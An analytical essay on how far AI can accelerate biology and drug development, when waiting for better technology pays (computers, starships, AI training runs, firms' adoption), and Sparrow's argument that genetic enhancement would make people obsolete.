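In 2020 governments and companies removed as much institutional delay as they could from the development of COVID-19 vaccines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that mRNA vaccines were approved in nine months, though this was authorisation for emergency use, and full approval in the United States followed in August 2021. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he says the usual path through the regulatory pipeline takes seven to eight years.

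Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped trial phases they normally run in sequence, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. These changes shortened development without making cells grow faster or side effects appear sooner, so institutions account for most of the usual delay for a vaccine against a fast-spreading disease.

The trials were also quick because infections were common and showed within days, and because the vaccines worked very well. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people, 170 cases of COVID-19 were enough to show that the vaccine worked, because 162 of them were in the placebo group. In an osteoporosis trial, events are less frequent and the effect is smaller. The nine months also don't include decades of earlier research on mRNA.

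Amodei thinks COVID vaccine approval should arguably have taken about two months. Participants in Pfizer's trial received two doses three weeks apart, so this would have left little more than a month after the second dose to count infections and side effects. Regulators could have accepted the risk of such a short follow-up in an emergency, but they couldn't have learned what happened after six months.

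### Can AI compress a century of biology?

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Such AI would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing robots or people to run them. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries, made perhaps once a year, which are often new ways to measure or alter living things. He believes AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence is that a small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and that many could have been made years earlier. Most also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel.

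In the model's terms, Amodei expects a much larger gain from each period of research but only a limited cut in cycle time. He is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them to learn what they can't deduce. If a drug took a year from start to finish, five to ten years would allow a few rounds of improvement, which he considers enough.

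His CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because much of the delay he describes came from missing data rather than missing insight. He says that CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, had been known since the 1980s, but that people took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. In 1987, biologists noticed the unusual repeats in bacterial DNA but didn't know what they were for. In 2005 they matched the sequences between the repeats to viruses, which they could do only because databases by then contained enough viral DNA. Experiments confirmed the link with immunity in 2007, and gene editing followed within about six years. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked most of this evidence.

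Replying to Amodei, McCarty similarly argues that biologists today can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. Many hope to build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace laboratory experiments, but they first need to measure how real cells change over time. McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment, which a robot that only follows instructions would not have noticed.

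AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is evidence both that AI can speed up biology and that a lack of data can hold it back. Researchers had taken about 50 years to work out the structures of half the proteins in the human body by hand. In 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for the proteins in the human body, replacing a great deal of slow laboratory work. But AlphaFold learned from those researchers' large, standardised collection of structures, and as the publication Transformer notes, no such collection exists for cancer. Measuring what is inside a tumour cell kills it, so researchers can't follow the same cell as it develops.

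David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, said that AI models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions because they are trained on human language (Fortune, 2026). That limit may apply only to the models of early 2026. Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist, raises an objection that would still apply to better models. She argues in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that biological complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a shortage of intelligence does.

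In an interview, Amodei suggested that clinical trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo argues that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. AI would also need much more data from people before it could predict success with near-certainty, and those data come from trials. Teslo therefore wants more and faster early trials, in which researchers learn how a drug behaves in the body.

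A drug's effectiveness and the length of its trial are somewhat more closely linked than Teslo suggests. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. A better drug can therefore shorten a trial a lot if recruitment takes up most of the time, but much less if most of the time is spent waiting for a late outcome. Amodei accepts that ageing is a hard case because it plays out over decades. In the 2026 essay he asks regulators to prepare for new surrogate endpoints and for AI methods that could replace some tests, such as toxicity studies in several animal species.

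### The limit on speeding up one step

Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years and AI makes 30% of the work ten times faster. Those three years shrink to 0.3, but the other seven remain, so the whole process still takes 7.3 years. In general,

new time = old time × (1 − f + f/s)

where *f* is the share of the time that AI affects and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the process would take seven years. Making the whole process ten times faster would require AI to speed up steps that account for more than 90% of the time. The formula limits how quickly one project can finish, not how many can run at once, which is why Amodei relies so heavily on parallel research.

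Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one example. The disease scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company identified the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030. AJMC, a medical news site, reports that Insilico needed 18 months to find the drug candidate and 30 months to complete the first tests in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists September 2026 as the date the first Phase 3 patient received the drug. The approximate timeline below counts from the end of 2019.

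| Step | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From target to drug candidate | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 months |
| Preparation and first tests in people | Mid-2021 to mid-2022 | 12 months |
| Phase 2 and preparation for Phase 3 | Mid-2022 to September 2026 | 51 months |
| Phase 3 recruitment | September 2026 to November 2028 (planned) | 26 months |
| Last patient's year of treatment, and first results | November 2028 to December 2029 (planned) | 13 months |
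| Application and review | December 2029 to September 2030 (planned) | 9 months |

The total is 129 months, or nearly eleven years. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that early drug discovery usually takes two and a half to four years, so finding the candidate in 18 months saved 12 to 30 months and shortened the whole process by about 9% to 19%. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after this stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even if AI had found the candidate in a day, development would still take more than nine years.

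Biology accounts for little of the eight years between the drug's first tests in people and its hoped-for approval. Each patient took the drug for 12 weeks in the Phase 2 trial and will take it for 52 weeks in Phase 3, a total of 64 weeks. Recruiting 320 patients for Phase 3 will take twice as long as treating any one of them. A drug with twice the effect could be tested on 80 patients, who could be recruited in six or seven months at the planned pace, saving more than a year and a half. However, a trial of 80 patients would reveal much less about side effects.

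The early results are promising but come from few patients. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients assigned to the highest daily dose, taken all at once, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 assigned to a placebo. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after Phase 3 starts if all goes well, which matches the company's plan.

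No drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval by October 2026. AIAIAI.FYI lists zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, as the closest, with a decision due in early 2027. Its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. The research president of Nimbus, which discovered the drug, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Other AI drug candidates have failed in early trials. Amodei himself wrote in 2026 that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

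This record is a poor test of current AI. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico found rentosertib's target in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Because drug development takes so long, drugs that depend on the AI of 2026 may not reach the market until the 2030s. The record is better evidence about trials, whose length depends on steps that better molecular design doesn't shorten.

### Where biology is fast

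Biological experiments can be very fast when the organism is small and the result appears immediately. *E. coli*, dividing every 20 minutes, goes through about 26,000 generations a year. At 25 years per generation, humans would need about 650,000 years to go through as many. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* is faster still, doubling every 9.4 minutes. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with such fast-growing organisms, which could shorten many experiments by a day or two.

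Continuous directed evolution uses this speed to improve proteins. In the method that Kevin Esvelt, Jacob Carlson and David Liu published in 2011, a virus that infects bacteria carries the gene for the protein being improved. The virus lacks another gene it needs to produce infectious offspring. The bacteria make up for the missing gene only if the protein does the desired job, and the better it does the job, the more infectious offspring the virus has. Fresh bacteria flow through the vessel, and viruses that don't spread fast enough are washed out. In one run, the method completed 200 rounds of evolution in eight days, or about one an hour, without anyone selecting the best variants by hand.

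The method works only if researchers can make the desired trait determine, within minutes, whether a virus survives. They can do this for many enzymes, but not for a longer human life or a more capable brain. Evolving a protein quickly can give researchers a better tool for altering such traits, but they still have to wait to see what it does in a person.

Davidson and Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, use fast-breeding organisms to estimate how quickly an automated economy could double. They expect AI to direct human workers first, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over physical work, including building more robots. To estimate the initial doubling time, they compare factories' output with their cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion in value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (misprinted as billions in the paper).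 If all that output went into more factories, this capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. A second estimate, based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction, also gives about a year.

The doubling time would then shrink as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar think that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings. The first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three after those would take three months each. The first eighteen doublings would take less than six years in total, and by then the doubling time would be about six days. In Sandberg's growth equation, this corresponds to an exponent φ of about 1.33, which makes the predicted number of robots infinite at a finite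 date, so the model has to fail before then.

Davidson and Hadshar use organisms as a guide to where the acceleration might stop. They consider bacteria, which can double within hours, too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies have brains, and can grow from egg to adult in a week and lay up to 100 eggs a day. In ideal conditions, a fruit fly population doubles in about a day and a rat population in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat doubling times of days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply.

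The flies show that physics allows a complex machine to copy itself in days. Faster copying may be possible, because evolution had no reason to find the fastest design. But the flies don't show that an economy could sustain this speed. If a pair's descendants doubled in number every day, they would outweigh the Earth in about 100 days, so flies can keep up that rate only while they have enough food and space.

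Flies also start with food that other organisms have made, whereas a robot economy has to mine, refine and generate everything it uses. It can't keep doubling faster than its slowest essential part, and building a factory now takes one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment that is slow to become cheaper could hold back the rest. They also suggest that some technologies won't accelerate until robots have built the infrastructure for experiments. More laboratories would let biologists run many more experiments at once, but wouldn't shorten a year-long trial.

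## When does slowness make a technology not worth starting?

A slow project can lose its value if a quicker one starts later and finishes first. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a starship's crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left later, in faster ships, have already settled there. A long biological project runs a similar risk while computing keeps improving. The risk depends mainly on how long the project takes compared with how quickly technology improves.

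### Waiting for a faster computer

A wait calculation shows whether starting later with a better technology would finish a task sooner. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) does this calculation for a scientist with a fixed budget and a long computation to run. The paper is playful in tone, but its mathematics is sound. It assumes that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that the scientist buys one computer and uses it until the job is done.

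Let *W* be the time the job would take on today's computer, *d* the doubling time, and *s* the time the scientist waits before buying. The job is then finished after

T(s) = s + W · 2^(−s/d)

The first term is the wait and the second is the running time on the newer machine. Waiting one more month costs a month, but it also shortens the job by about 1/26 of its length. The gain exceeds the cost only if the job would take more than 26 months. In general, waiting helps only if W is greater than the e-folding time, τ = d/0.693. The best wait is the one at which the derivative of T is zero:

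T′(s) = 1 − (W/τ) · 2^(−s/d) = 0, so s = τ · ln(W/τ)

A job started after the best wait takes exactly τ to run, however long it would have taken if started immediately. The table gives examples for an 18-month doubling time.

| Job length on today's computer | Best wait | Finished after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 12 months | None |
| 26 months | None | 26 months | None |
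| 41 months | 12 months | 38 months | 3 months |
| 52 months | 18 months | 44 months | 8 months |
| 104 months | 36 months | 62 months | 42 months |

For the 52-month job, the scientist waits 18 months, buys a computer that is twice as fast, and needs 26 months to finish. Buying six months earlier or later delays the result by less than a month.

The formula assumes that better technology shortens the whole job, but many biological projects include a part that it can't shorten, such as a childhood or a year of treatment in a trial. If that part takes time *F*, the project finishes after s + F + W · 2^(−s/d). The best wait is the same as before because F is the same whenever the project starts, so only the part that technology can shorten counts towards the threshold.

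Rentosertib, the lung drug that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows the difference this makes. Finding the drug candidate took 18 months of a planned 129. Even if AI had been halving the time for this step every 18 months, waiting for better AI would have delayed the drug, because the step was shorter than the 26-month threshold. A project can therefore take more than a decade and still be worth starting at once. The calculation is different for people who want a better result rather than an earlier one, such as prospective parents who delay having children until embryo selection improves.

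### Starships and training runs

Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) applied the wait calculation to a voyage to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. At 150 kilometres per second, the trip would take 12,000 years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result that the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, when the journey would take 145 years and the travellers would arrive 780 years from now. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, quotes another of Kennedy's examples, in which a ship leaves after 690 years and makes the trip in 100, arriving ten years later than the ship that left at the best time.

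Kennedy gives the growth rate as 1.4% a year, but these dates fit the formula only if speed grows about half as fast, doubling every hundred years. The 1.4% may describe growth in the available energy, which would explain the difference because doubling a ship's speed takes four times the energy. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, treats the 1.4% as growth in speed and reports Kennedy's total as 712 years.

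Heller's own estimate of the growth rate is much higher. He compared a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one metre per second, with the space probe Voyager 1, which was leaving the solar system at 17,000 metres per second in 2015. This gives growth of 4.72% a year, a doubling time of 15 years and a threshold of almost 22 years. If a trip would take 100 years today, travellers would arrive soonest by waiting 33 years and then travelling for 22.

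Speed can't keep doubling near the speed of light, so Heller also ran the calculation with energy growing instead of speed. He found no reason to delay a launch to Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, once a probe can travel at about 20% of the speed of light, because the trip would then take less than 22 years. For Sirius, which is twice as far away, it would be worth waiting another 13 years, until probes reached 36% of the speed of light.

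These dates depend heavily on the growth rate, which the historical record supports poorly. Readers commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) pointed out that horses could already gallop at 45 miles per hour, far faster than the first locomotive. Starting the record with a horse would lower the growth rate to about 3.2% a year and raise the threshold to 31 years. Another reader objected that Voyager 1 belongs in the 1970s, when it was launched, and that the speed of craft leaving Earth has hardly increased since the 1960s. A 211-year average doesn't show this plateau. Heller claims only that these results follow if the growth continues.

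AI developers face a similar choice when they plan a training run. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer who has a fixed budget and a deadline and wants as much computing as possible by then. Starting later buys better chips but leaves less time to use them. If *H*(S) is the computing power per dollar available at the start date *S*, and *D* is the deadline, the developer gets

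F(S) = H(S) · (D − S)

per dollar. If H grows at a rate *g*, this is greatest when the run lasts 1/g, which is again the e-folding time. Chips alone gave a limit of 3.6 years. With Hernandez and Brown's estimate of progress in algorithms added, it fell to 1.2 years. Growing budgets gave developers a further reason to wait and cut the limit to 6.5 months, provided they couldn't add chips during a run. In May 2026 the page gained a calculation for developers who can add chips but can't change their algorithms midway, with a limit of 10.2 months.

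Epoch AI later updated its estimate of the longest training run worth starting, given progress in chips and algorithms, to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The update used newer figures and assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve sixfold a year, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, the limit would be less than six months. Training times for leading language models have multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020 and would reach 8.6 months around May 2027 if that trend continued. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so that growth may slow once runs stop getting longer, unless developers use more chips at once.

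| What improves | Doubling time | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at a fixed price, as assumed in 1999 | 18 months | 26 months |
| Starships, as assumed in 2006 | 100 years | 144 years |
| Starships, on the 1804–2015 speed record | 15 years | 22 years |
| AI training, chips only (2022 estimate) | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| AI training, chips and algorithms (2022 estimate) | 10 months | 1.2 years |
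| AI training, chips and algorithms (later update) | 6 months | 8.6 months |

The faster a technology improves, the shorter a project must be to be worth starting now. Even if drug development took half as long every ten years, waiting to start would bring an earlier finish only for projects of more than 14 years. Rentosertib's development is planned to take nearly eleven years, so developers who expect only that much improvement have no reason to wait for it.

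### Why buyers put off new technology

Firms face much the same choice when they expect a better machine soon. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers' decisions depend strongly on when they expect improvements and how important they expect them to be.

Suppose a firm needs a machine for the next ten years. Today's model costs $100,000 and saves $20,000 a year, for a net gain of $100,000. Next year's model will cost the same and save $25,000 a year, so the firm would gain $125,000 over the remaining nine years if it waited. If next year's model saved only $22,000 a year, the firm would gain $98,000 by waiting and should buy now. Waiting is better only if next year's model saves at least about 11% more per year than today's. Today's machine is profitable in both cases, and the firm waits in the first case only to avoid paying for two machines.

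Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, studied when a firm that already owns an older version of a technology should buy a newer one. They found that it should buy once the gap between the best available technology and its own exceeds a certain threshold. One small improvement may not justify the price of a new machine, but improvements add up until the gap is large enough.

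Balcer and Lippman also claimed that faster technological change raises the threshold, so that buyers hold out for a bigger improvement. Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in their proof. The claim may still be true, since buyers plausibly become choosier when they expect more. But faster change also widens the gap more quickly, so a firm with a higher threshold might still replace its machines more often.

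Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modelled how firms make adoption decisions when they expect the best current technology to improve, tested the predictions with data, and found support for Rosenberg's argument. The argument implies that a government can delay the use of new machines by promoting research into better ones, because buyers fear that whatever they buy now will soon lose its value. It also implies that slow adoption is weak evidence against a technology, since buyers may be holding back because they expect it to improve quickly.

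### When a different technology may arrive first

A different kind of technology can also make a project obsolete. One reader of Centauri Dreams noted that during a probe's 20-year flight to a nearby star, engineers might build space telescopes that take better pictures of the star's planets than the probe could. Even a faster probe launched later would then be unnecessary. AI could likewise make reprogenetics (selecting or editing future children's genomes) obsolete.

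A simple model shows how much this risk matters. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the authors above. Suppose that a project pays nothing for *L* years and then pays a benefit *b* every year until a rival displaces it. Let *r* be the discount rate, the rate at which a benefit loses value the longer people have to wait for it. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance that the rival arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. The probability that the project is still useful after *t* years is e^(−ht), so its value today is

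V = ∫ b · e^(−rt) · e^(−ht) dt, from t = L to infinity = b · e^(−(r+h)L) / (r + h)

The hazard reduces the project's value because the rival may arrive before the project yields anything, or arrive later and cut the returns short. The table compares a lag of 20 years, about the time a person takes to grow up, with a lag of one year, using a 3% discount rate.

| Hazard rate | Value with a 20-year lag | Value with a 1-year lag |
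|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3b | 32.3b |
| 0.05 a year | 2.5b | 11.5b |
| 0.10 a year | 0.57b | 6.8b |

The slow project is worth more than half as much as the fast one if there is no rival, but only about a twelfth as much at a hazard of 0.10. At that hazard, the chance that the rival does not arrive within 20 years is e^(−2), or about 14%. If the slow project cost 2b, it would be worth starting at a hazard of 0.05 but not at 0.10.

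Unlike the wait calculation, this model gives no reason to start later. If the hazard and the lag stay the same, a delay postpones the benefits and gives the rival more time to arrive first. A project that isn't worth its cost today won't become worthwhile next year unless its lag or cost falls, or the rival looks less likely.

The project's estimated value also depends on how a forecaster handles uncertainty about the rival. Suppose the forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 0.10. The project is worth 18.3b in the first case and 0.57b in the second, so its expected value is 9.4b, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the rival never arrives. Using the average hazard of 0.05 would give only 2.5b. A slow project can therefore be worth paying for even if a rival will probably overtake it, provided that the forecaster isn't too sure it will.

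A fixed arrival date for the rival has the opposite effect. With a constant hazard of 0.05, the rival arrives after 20 years on average. If people knew that the rival would arrive after exactly 20 years and make the project useless, a project with a 20-year lag would be worth nothing instead of 2.5b.

### When starting early is better

The wait calculation treats a project as a fixed amount of work that teaches people nothing along the way. In early 2024 Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation and AI at the Wharton School, described a more complicated case in One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*. His team had spent nearly a decade building games and simulations to teach business skills. After GPT-4 came out, they could do much of the same by giving the model written instructions. Mollick concluded that the team could have waited, but that they couldn't have built the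 AI versions without what they learned from making the games. He warned against a "learning trap", in which people put off work that AI may eventually do and so never learn how to do it.

One of his readers added that a starship crew can't fit an engine invented on Earth after they leave, whereas a software team can switch to a better AI model halfway through a project and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem. A project that can adopt improvements as they arrive has much less to gain from starting late.

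However, what people learn may not carry over completely to a new technology. *Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of economic research, discusses models in which workers' skills are specific to one technology, which makes switching less attractive. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model (*The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing*, 1994), practice with any one technology can improve output only up to a limit, so long-run growth requires repeated switching to better ones. Early experience is most valuable when it concerns the problem rather than the tool. For example, knowing what makes a good negotiation exercise is still useful after a change of software.

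People can also overestimate what they would have gained by waiting. A reader of Centauri Dreams recalled running a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine. By the mid-2000s, a three-year-old home computer that had cost $400 could have done it in under two hours. Starting at once was still the quickest way to get the answer, because a one-year job is well below the 26-month threshold. The reader had the result about two decades before the home computer existed.

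The same reader pointed out that if everyone waited for faster computers, the sales that pay for progress would collapse. The formula's doubling time is therefore a safe assumption for one buyer among millions but not for a whole society. Kennedy calls this problem the incentive trap, in which a civilisation may keep postponing interstellar travel because each generation expects a faster ship later. In a reply on the site, he argued that innovations result from overall economic growth, which is surprisingly resilient. But a technology with no other use won't necessarily benefit from that growth. The reader's example was a drive that explodes nuclear bombs behind a ship, which nobody would develop for use on Earth. Brain-mapping methods may be more like this drive than like computer chips, because few people outside research buy them. If the researchers who need them all wait for lower prices,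 the prices may not fall.

Progress may also stop for other reasons. Someone who waits 18 months to start the 52-month computation saves 8 months if computers improve as expected. If they don't improve at all, waiting delays the result by 18 months. If these are the only possible outcomes, waiting saves time on average only when the chance of the expected improvement exceeds about 69%. The risk is smaller for someone who can watch progress and start as soon as it stalls. Kennedy also advises against waiting for a breakthrough, because he thinks a sudden leap in travel technology is unlikely and because leaving early may be better if growth rates change.

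Uncertainty can also favour short projects. Sevilla and colleagues expect it to make training runs shorter than their limits, because developers who can't predict progress don't want to tie up money for long. Unlike Kennedy's travellers, who can't turn back, developers who choose short runs can change their plans.

A slow project can still be worth starting if it provides some benefit early or keeps some after a rival arrives. With a 20-year lag and a hazard of 0.10, the project in the displacement model was worth 0.57b. If it also provided a fifth of its yearly benefit between years 5 and 20, it would be worth 1.26b, more than twice as much. If it instead kept a quarter of its yearly benefit after the rival arrived, it would be worth 5.0b, almost nine times the original value. Good health, for example, would still be valuable to people whose jobs a machine had taken over.

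The two technologies may even make each other more useful. Kennedy suggests that a civilisation able to launch several ships could encourage people to leave early by promising that others would follow with newer technology. The first settlers would then benefit from the faster ships. If the rival's arrival in the displacement model doubles the project's yearly benefit instead of ending it, the slow project is worth 18.3b if the rival never comes, 34.1b at a hazard of 0.05 and 36.0b at a hazard of 0.10. Expecting the other technology sooner therefore strengthens the case for starting.

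## Would parents reject a genetic enhancement that will soon be out of date?

Someone who expects a better phone next year can buy one now and replace it later. Parents who choose genes for a child can't do this, because the child keeps those genes for life. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has built an argument on this difference. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, considered many kinds of enhancement, including drugs and brain implants, while Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's child*, concentrated on editing embryos. For genetic enhancement, the argument runs as follows:

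1. Nobody can yet enhance people genetically to any great extent, so the prospect matters today only if the technology is going to improve rapidly.
2. Genetic enhancement has to take place in the embryo, so each person receives it once and can't update it.
3. If the technology keeps improving rapidly, younger children will soon have better enhancements than those born a few years earlier.
4. Every enhanced person will therefore become obsolete early in life, which means losing relative value because something better has been produced since.

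Sparrow uses "rapidly" to mean roughly the pace of consumer electronics, where a leading product looks clunky after five years and embarrassingly out of date after ten. The argument doesn't apply to curing diseases, because a healthy person doesn't become less healthy when doctors find a better cure. Sparrow also accepts that enhanced people could improve themselves further by other means, such as drugs.

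He draws three conclusions, which need separate tests:

- parents have a reason to delay having children;
- being surpassed harms enhanced people;
- people come to be seen as products.

### When a year's delay pays

If genetic enhancement improved rapidly, Sparrow writes, "it would never be the right moment to conceive children", because waiting would always offer better genes. This would be true if waiting were free. But fertility falls with age, pregnancy becomes riskier, and older parents have fewer years with their child. As in any wait calculation, another year's delay pays only if

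improvement in the enhancement during that year > cost of that year's delay

Suppose parents measure the gains and losses from waiting in years of healthy life for the child. The first year of waiting counts as a loss of 0.2 healthy years, the second 0.4, the third 0.6 and so on. The table shows the best length of wait for three rates of improvement. All the figures are invented.

| Yearly improvement | Best wait | Better enhancement | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
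|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 healthy years | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 healthy years | 2 years | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 healthy years | 7 years | 10.5 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

In each case there is a best time to conceive, even though the technology keeps improving afterwards. Waiting another year would always be better only if the yearly improvement itself grew fast enough. If the enhancement were worth two healthy years today and its value grew by 25% a year, each year's improvement would outweigh the loss from waiting that year, and the parents would wait until they could barely have children. Sparrow acknowledged this limit in 2015, noting that parents who delay too long miss out altogether. Freezing eggs or embryos would reduce the loss from waiting and so lengthen the best wait.

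The example counts only benefits that don't depend on how a child compares with others, because waiting does little to improve a child's rank. A child conceived in 2040 gets better genes than one conceived in 2035, but if progress is steady, younger people will surpass both at the same age. Parents who mainly want their child to come out ahead therefore have little reason to wait, unless they expect progress to slow. Waiting is worthwhile for benefits such as a longer healthy life, which a person keeps after being surpassed.

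### A different child

If parents delay enhancement by conceiving later, they will have a different child, because a different egg and sperm produce a different person. This makes it misleading to say, as Sparrow did in 2015, that children will be better off the longer their parents delay enhancing them. Sparrow raises the problem in *People, progress, & products* (2015), a set of lecture slides, by asking whether you would have had a better life if your parents had had a child five years younger in your place. You would not have had a better life, because you would not have existed.

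In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, a reply to Sparrow, the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu imagines parents who can conceive Jonny now and edit his genes so that he lives to 160, or wait ten years and conceive Wilma, who will live to 320. If they choose Jonny, he can't complain that they should have waited, since waiting would have given the extra years to someone else. But if they could have kept Jonny's embryo frozen for ten years and then edited it, he himself would have lived to 320, and his complaint would be reasonable. Savulescu suggests that a law against freezing embryos for long periods would avoid such regrets.

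Such a law would remove Jonny's grounds for complaint without lengthening his life. His parents may still have had a reason to wait. Savulescu is known for the principle of "procreative beneficence", which The Dispatch describes as a moral duty for parents using in vitro fertilisation to choose the embryos likely to have the best lives. Similar reasoning would favour waiting for Wilma, even though choosing Jonny harms nobody. The difference in identity therefore weakens Jonny's reason for regret more than his parents' reason to wait.

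### Does being surpassed harm people?

Adults today are at their peak, relative to other people, for perhaps 20 to 30 years. Sparrow thinks rapid progress could shorten this to two or three years in their early twenties. Employers would then prefer younger people, and those who had been surpassed would envy them. He cites evidence that people mind being below others more than they enjoy being above them. Someone who wanted an enhancement only for its own sake would still have to compete for jobs with people who had better ones.

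Savulescu replies that a longer, healthier life is good regardless of what anyone else has. If his parents could have given him 160 years of life instead of 80, he would be furious to learn that a regulator had stopped them because later children might live to 320. He adds that life expectancy was about 50 a century ago, and that Sparrow presumably wouldn't have opposed its rise to 80. This is a strong reply for health and lifespan, but those are the easiest cases. A better memory is partly good in itself and partly useful for competing for jobs, and a person loses the second benefit when better-enhanced candidates arrive.

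A child whose parents refused enhancement would still face this competition. Suppose an enhancement benefits its recipient by 3 units, everyone loses 5 to competition from better-enhanced younger people, and unenhanced people lose another 2. If all parents choose enhancement, each child ends up at −2. A child whose parents alone refuse ends up at −7. If nobody could enhance, everyone would be at 0. Each couple therefore has good reason to enhance, although all of them would be better off under a ban.

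Sparrow therefore thinks that individual parents would accept the enhancement, but that citizens might rationally vote to prohibit it. He compares the situation to littering in *Human enhancements may lead to a worse off society* (2015), an article from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Electromaterials Science. One person's litter makes little difference, so dropping it is individually rational, but if everyone reasons this way, they all end up with dirty streets.

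The case for a ban depends on the size of the gains and losses. If the enhancement were worth 6 units instead of 3, universal enhancement would leave everyone at +1 and a ban would do harm. Sparrow argues that being surpassed could harm people more than the enhancement benefits them, because rising incomes in rich countries haven't brought matching increases in well-being. He acknowledges that researchers dispute this finding. Surpassed people might also benefit from what younger people discover or earn, though Sparrow doubts that the gains would be widely shared. He leaves the balance to be judged case by case and reaches no overall verdict on genetic enhancement in his 2019 paper.

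In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, the philosopher John Danaher questions how much people would lose by becoming obsolete. He distinguishes being surpassed in a few activities from being surpassed in nearly everything. In the first case, people can switch to something else. He doubts that the second is possible in any strict sense, because people value friendship and games for their own sake. Computers have long beaten people at chess, yet human tournaments remain popular.

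Danaher would rather change what society values than stop the technology. He thinks people could welcome obsolescence if nobody expected them to prove their worth by being productive. He also thinks obsolescence could free them from unwelcome demands. As an example, he quotes the French writer Anne-Thérèse de Lambert, who thought old age freed women from the tyranny of other people's opinions.

This would require a society that supports people whether or not employers want them, and parents choosing genes today can't count on one. Danaher also concedes that losing rank to other people hurts more deeply than losing it to machines, though he considers machines the more immediate threat. That concession helps Sparrow, whose argument is about competition between people.

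### Would people come to be seen as products?

Sparrow's 2019 paper builds on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's argument that genetic enhancement blurs the line between people, who are born, and things, which are made. Sparrow adds that obsolescence is something that happens to things. If each year's children count as better than the previous year's, people can be ranked by date like models of a car, and whoever designs a child's genes has to allow for how soon those genes will be out of date.

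*Genomic Obsolescence* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2019) argues that this reasoning is incomplete. Even if enhancement makes genes obsolete, it threatens people's moral status only if that status depends on something that obsolescence changes. If it depends on capacities such as reason, improving them shouldn't reduce anyone's status. Status might instead depend on how people treat one another. For that case, Klincewicz and Frank point to assisted reproduction, which also uses technology to handle embryos but hasn't led people to treat the resulting children as products.

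These points are strong objections to the claim that people would actually become products, but weaker objections to Sparrow's claim that people would come to see themselves that way. Children conceived by in vitro fertilisation are a weak test of Sparrow's claim, because nobody thinks those conceived in 2020 have better genes than those conceived in 2015. Commercial embryo screening may be a better one. The Dispatch quotes a writer who fears that screening could lead parents to view embryos as a consumer product, but this is a prediction, not a finding about how parents treat their children.

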